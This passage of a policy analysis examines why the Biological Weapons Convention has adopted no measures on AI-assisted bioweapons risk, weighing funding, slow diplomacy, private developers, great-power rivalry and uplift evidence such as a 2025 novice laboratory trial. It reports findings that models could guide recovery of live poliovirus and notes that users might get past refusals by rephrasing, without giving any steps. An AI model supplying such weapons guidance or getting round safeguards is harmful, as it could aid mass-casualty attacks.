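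There are clear signs that the BWC was short of money and staff. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, told the August 2025 session in a video message that it lacked "sustainable funding and dedicated technical capacity". The secretariat had gained an additional post in 2022, but the UN Secretary-General's statement, *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*, described it as "modestly reinforced".

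Governments are also short of staff. In 2024, 113 of the treaty's 187 members submitted the annual forms about their own laboratories, more than in any earlier year. Bhutan argued that the others mainly lacked resources, not political will. Governments that struggle to complete these forms are unlikely to draft international rules for AI.

Diplomats also change posts every few years. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. In CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie estimates that perhaps only a handful of the government delegates in the room in February 2026 had been through that process. He found the lack of experience "palpable" in some interventions. Diplomats who wanted to learn about the subject did have a way to do so, because the UN research institute UNIDIR has held dialogues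 on how science can strengthen the treaty (Lopez Conte, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026).

Richer bodies produced better advice but no firmer duties. The WHO has thousands of staff and still left AI out of its 2026 supplement, while the OPCW published a substantial but non-binding report on AI. Staff seem to help a body give good advice quickly, but governments decide whether the advice becomes a rule.

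The small size of the BWC's office is also a choice by the governments that fund it. Its annual budget of about $2 million is trivial for most of the largest contributors. The shortage of resources is real, but it doesn't explain why these governments did not fix it.

### Slow diplomacy and fast AI

If the speed of AI explained the small output, we would expect negotiators to have produced measures that AI then overtook, and to have done better with technologies that develop more slowly.

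Neither is true of the BWC. The Working Group has adopted no measure that AI could overtake, and its members had not dealt with older subjects either. In 1993, a group of government experts identified 21 possible ways to verify compliance with the treaty, and according to CBW Events nobody has examined the technical side thoroughly since. Guthrie mentions the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which predates ChatGPT by roughly ten years, alongside AI as a development whose implications governments still need to work out.

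Speed does limit what an advisory body could do. If the mechanism's first report arrives about six years after the decision to develop the mechanism, it cannot help anyone decide whether to release a particular model. But a rule requiring developers to test their models would not need rewriting for each new model, because the duty could stay the same while the tests changed.

Governments have also moved faster elsewhere. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them, and the Commission could enforce them less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The summits produced texts within days but still set no duties. Slowness mostly describes what happened in the BWC, and itself needs explaining.

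### Safeguards in private hands

The BWC binds states, but companies and universities build the models. If this mismatch matters, we would expect to find safeguards where someone directly controls developers, and to find that BWC negotiators spent little time on private firms.

*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists what AI companies themselves had done by April 2026. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards in its instructions for model behaviour, and Anthropic used classifiers that check content in real time. Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, but a refusal rate does not measure how useful the remaining answers were or what a persistent user could get by rephrasing. Among the international bodies, only the EU, which can regulate companies directly, created an enforceable duty.

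The BWC reaches private firms through national law. Before August 2025, national implementation had been on the Working Group's formal agenda only once, in August 2023. The section on it was also the shortest in the rolling text that the Chair circulated that summer, and consisted mostly of encouragement.

The treaty's structure did not force this result. Guthrie points out that the BWC is an agreement between states, not governments, so it covers everything that happens within a member state, including activities the government does not own or run. He also notes that past smuggling networks showed a country can host companies that contribute to weapons programmes without its authorities knowing. The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds only states, yet its members open private plants to inspectors. BWC members could have agreed to require national laws on testing AI models.

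An AI measure under the Biological Weapons Convention would have taken a long time, because 189 governments would have had to agree on it and then each pass legislation. Governments with large AI industries could get results sooner by dealing with their own companies, so they may have seen little reason to raise the subject in Geneva. That would help to explain why nobody proposed an AI measure there, although no government is on record as giving this reason.

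Resolution 1540 shows that a legal way to regulate private firms is not enough by itself. The EU had one, plus a supervisor and a large market that companies did not want to lose.

### Rivalry among the major powers

If rivalry were decisive, governments should divide into blocs, and allies should reach firm agreements once their rivals are out of the room.

BWC members are partly divided into blocs, but many of their disputes did not follow those lines. Iran and Russia promised to cooperate at the BWC, and Russia has declared itself a "Group of One" among the treaty's regional groups. China and the United States disagreed over the Tianjin guidelines on scientists' conduct. But the Netherlands and the United States, which are allies, also disagreed about accepting money from the EU. In August 2026, Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same paragraph, and Meyer joked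 about the two agreeing.

Agreements among allies were not much firmer. The G7's code is voluntary. Neither China nor Russia was among the signatories at Seoul, but the ministers still did not produce shared thresholds by the Paris summit. The OPCW's AI group met in Shanghai and received American money, so rivals could cooperate on technical work.

Rivalry probably made concessions in Geneva harder, and it may have led to Russia's objection in 2024, though Russia's motives are not public. Rivalry does not explain why friendly governments asked so little of each other. Commercial competition is a more likely explanation, since allies also compete for AI companies. Vice President Vance's warning in Paris against excessive regulation is limited evidence for this, since it is a single speech.

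### Whether the threat was proven

Governments might also have held back because nobody had shown that AI gives real help to a weapon maker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for this. It reports a randomised trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous content.

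Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells, not a dangerous pathogen. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

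The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

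The main result does not prove that the models were useless. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last week. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so practised users might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" or of what people could do with additional tools built around the models. The trial also does not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. No comparable public trial with 2026 models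 appears to exist.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

Other research is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe earlier experiments by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, neither of which found that AI gave a significant advantage over the internet alone. In a 2026 study, however, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. On a test of practical virology questions, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering in their own specialities scored 22.1%. One later analysis argues that trials like Hong's understate the danger because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. It found that leading models could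 accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. But Chan and colleagues note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed in a laboratory.

Official concern grew over the same period. In October 2025, the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warned that AI could soon help users develop biological weapons but called the evidence "limited and contested". In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that advances in AI's scientific abilities had heightened concern about such misuse. It also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, so better evidence may not come quickly.

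All this gives governments a fair reason to hesitate over expensive rules, but doubt about the evidence does not explain their behaviour well. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, after most of the Working Group's meetings. CBW Events describes no delegation opposing an AI measure because the danger was unproven. In 2024 the ministers at Seoul accepted that models could give meaningful help to weapon makers, but they imposed no duties. As concern grew later, the summit texts stopped mentioning biology, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

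Incomplete evidence probably made it easier for governments to leave the subject alone, but it did not stop those who wanted to act. AI developers added safeguards as a precaution, and the EU wrote its rules before the trial began.

### Is an agreement realistic?

James Lewis thinks that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, sets out three conditions:

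- the parties must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis
- they must all agree that they need to deal with it, which he thinks China and Russia do not
- few of them should take part, because each additional participant makes agreement harder

Because of the third condition, he rejects the United Nations as a place to start. He also does not want company leaders to negotiate as equals with governments, because the talks might then turn into seminars. He thinks any AI agreement without China would have limited value, but warns that China might join talks mainly to slow the United States.

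The record supports much of this. The BWC's experience with 189 members is close to what he would predict, and the most promising new channel in 2026 was a dialogue between two governments, the United States and China. They announced it less than a month after his article appeared. This weakens his claim that China would not engage, though the two have so far agreed only to talk.

The best argument against a small group is that it would miss much of the problem. People in 76 countries make biological AI tools, and many of the most worrying ones are free to download. An agreement between two or three powers could cover the leading chatbots but not a design tool from a university in another country. Negotiators would also need the companies' knowledge to write a sensible test, even if the companies had no vote.

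His first condition is also questionable. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the BWC during the Cold War without a biological equivalent of the missile crisis. Lewis could answer that the treaty had no verification and that the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. That is a serious answer, but it concerns enforcement rather than whether rivals can agree.

Lewis also plays down the danger. He believes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not remove the risk of infecting one's own side. He writes that nobody has used one apart from attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. He omits the Japanese army's germ warfare in China before and during the Second World War, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Hong and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how easy such weapons are to make, at least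 for novices, since very few participants finished even a simplified exercise. That difficulty is reassuring only as long as AI does not reduce it. Lewis does not want to abandon the BWC, and he asks what governments should add to existing agreements like it.

### Strengthening the BWC

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and researchers at UNIDIR would rather improve the treaty than look for a substitute. David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, think decisions in the coming months will determine whether the BWC can adapt to new biological risks. They think new mechanisms will matter only if governments have the money, expertise and political support to use them. They want non-governmental organisations to explain new science to negotiators, develop reporting tools and help small delegations.

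UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) proposes strengthening compliance monitoring in small steps, and argues that governing dual-use science will require new thinking about which actors take part. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture.

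A sceptic can point out that even if delegations adopted the whole draft in December 2026 and the Review Conference approved it unchanged, no government would have to test or restrict an AI model. Defending the draft as a small step is weak if each step takes five years. Covering more threats would also give delegations more to disagree about, and they have already struggled to finish a text that names no technology.

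Supporters of the BWC can reasonably reply that an institution has to exist before it can take on AI, as the OPCW's advisory board did. Once experts were reporting every year, a government that wanted AI rules could cite their findings and propose the rules at a regular meeting. The draft is therefore worth adopting as preparation. But the OPCW's better-equipped group did not recommend a duty for developers, so there is little reason to expect the BWC's smaller mechanism to produce one unless governments ask for it.

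### Moving to the 1925 Geneva Protocol

Individual delegates have talked about taking the work to another forum, but no government has formally proposed it. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie writes that after a failure many members would not want to spend four more years on a process that might achieve nothing.

He suggests the Geneva Protocol as an alternative, and its scope would cover investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice to support them. Because the Protocol has no Article X, the move would also avoid one of the better-supported proposed causes of the BWC's delay.

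Governments have bypassed a consensus-based forum before. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, so a group of governments led by Canada negotiated a separate treaty the following year. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

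The Protocol would also be a poor place to make rules for AI. It deals with use in war, while AI-enabled biological risk arises mainly when somebody, possibly a private individual in peacetime, designs or makes a weapon. Governments would have to create a secretariat and regular meetings, since it has neither. Russia and Iran are parties to it and could raise their objections there. Developing countries might see the change as a way for richer ones to get the security measures without paying for cooperation. The proposal makes more sense for investigating attacks, which the UN Secretary-General can already do, than for preventing AI from contributing to them.

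### Upholding the ban

Another response is that the small output isn't a failure, because the BWC's job is to uphold a ban that already applies to weapons designed with AI. *Biological Weapons* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, describes the prohibition as comprehensive, although it also argues for strengthening the treaty. A list of AI rules could become obsolete, or suggest that anything missing from it was allowed.

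Guthrie's account of the August 2025 discussions supports another part of this view. He writes that each state party is by definition responsible for national implementation, so the BWC as a whole can do little more than encourage and assist. If so, the lack of a common rule on testing AI models is no more a failure than the lack of one on laboratory door locks, since national parliaments can write both rules.

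The treaty and its members' decisions provide the best reply to the argument that the ban was enough. Article IV includes a duty to prevent, Article XII requires Review Conferences to take new science into account, and the Working Group's mandate covers new science too. Members also spent 55 days discussing how to strengthen the ban, which they would not have needed to do if they had thought it was enough.

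The BWC's defenders are right that the treaty never committed its members to regulating AI models, so the absence of such a rule does not by itself show that the treaty has failed. But the members did promise to create a body to advise them on new science. They have not created it and are behind their own schedule.
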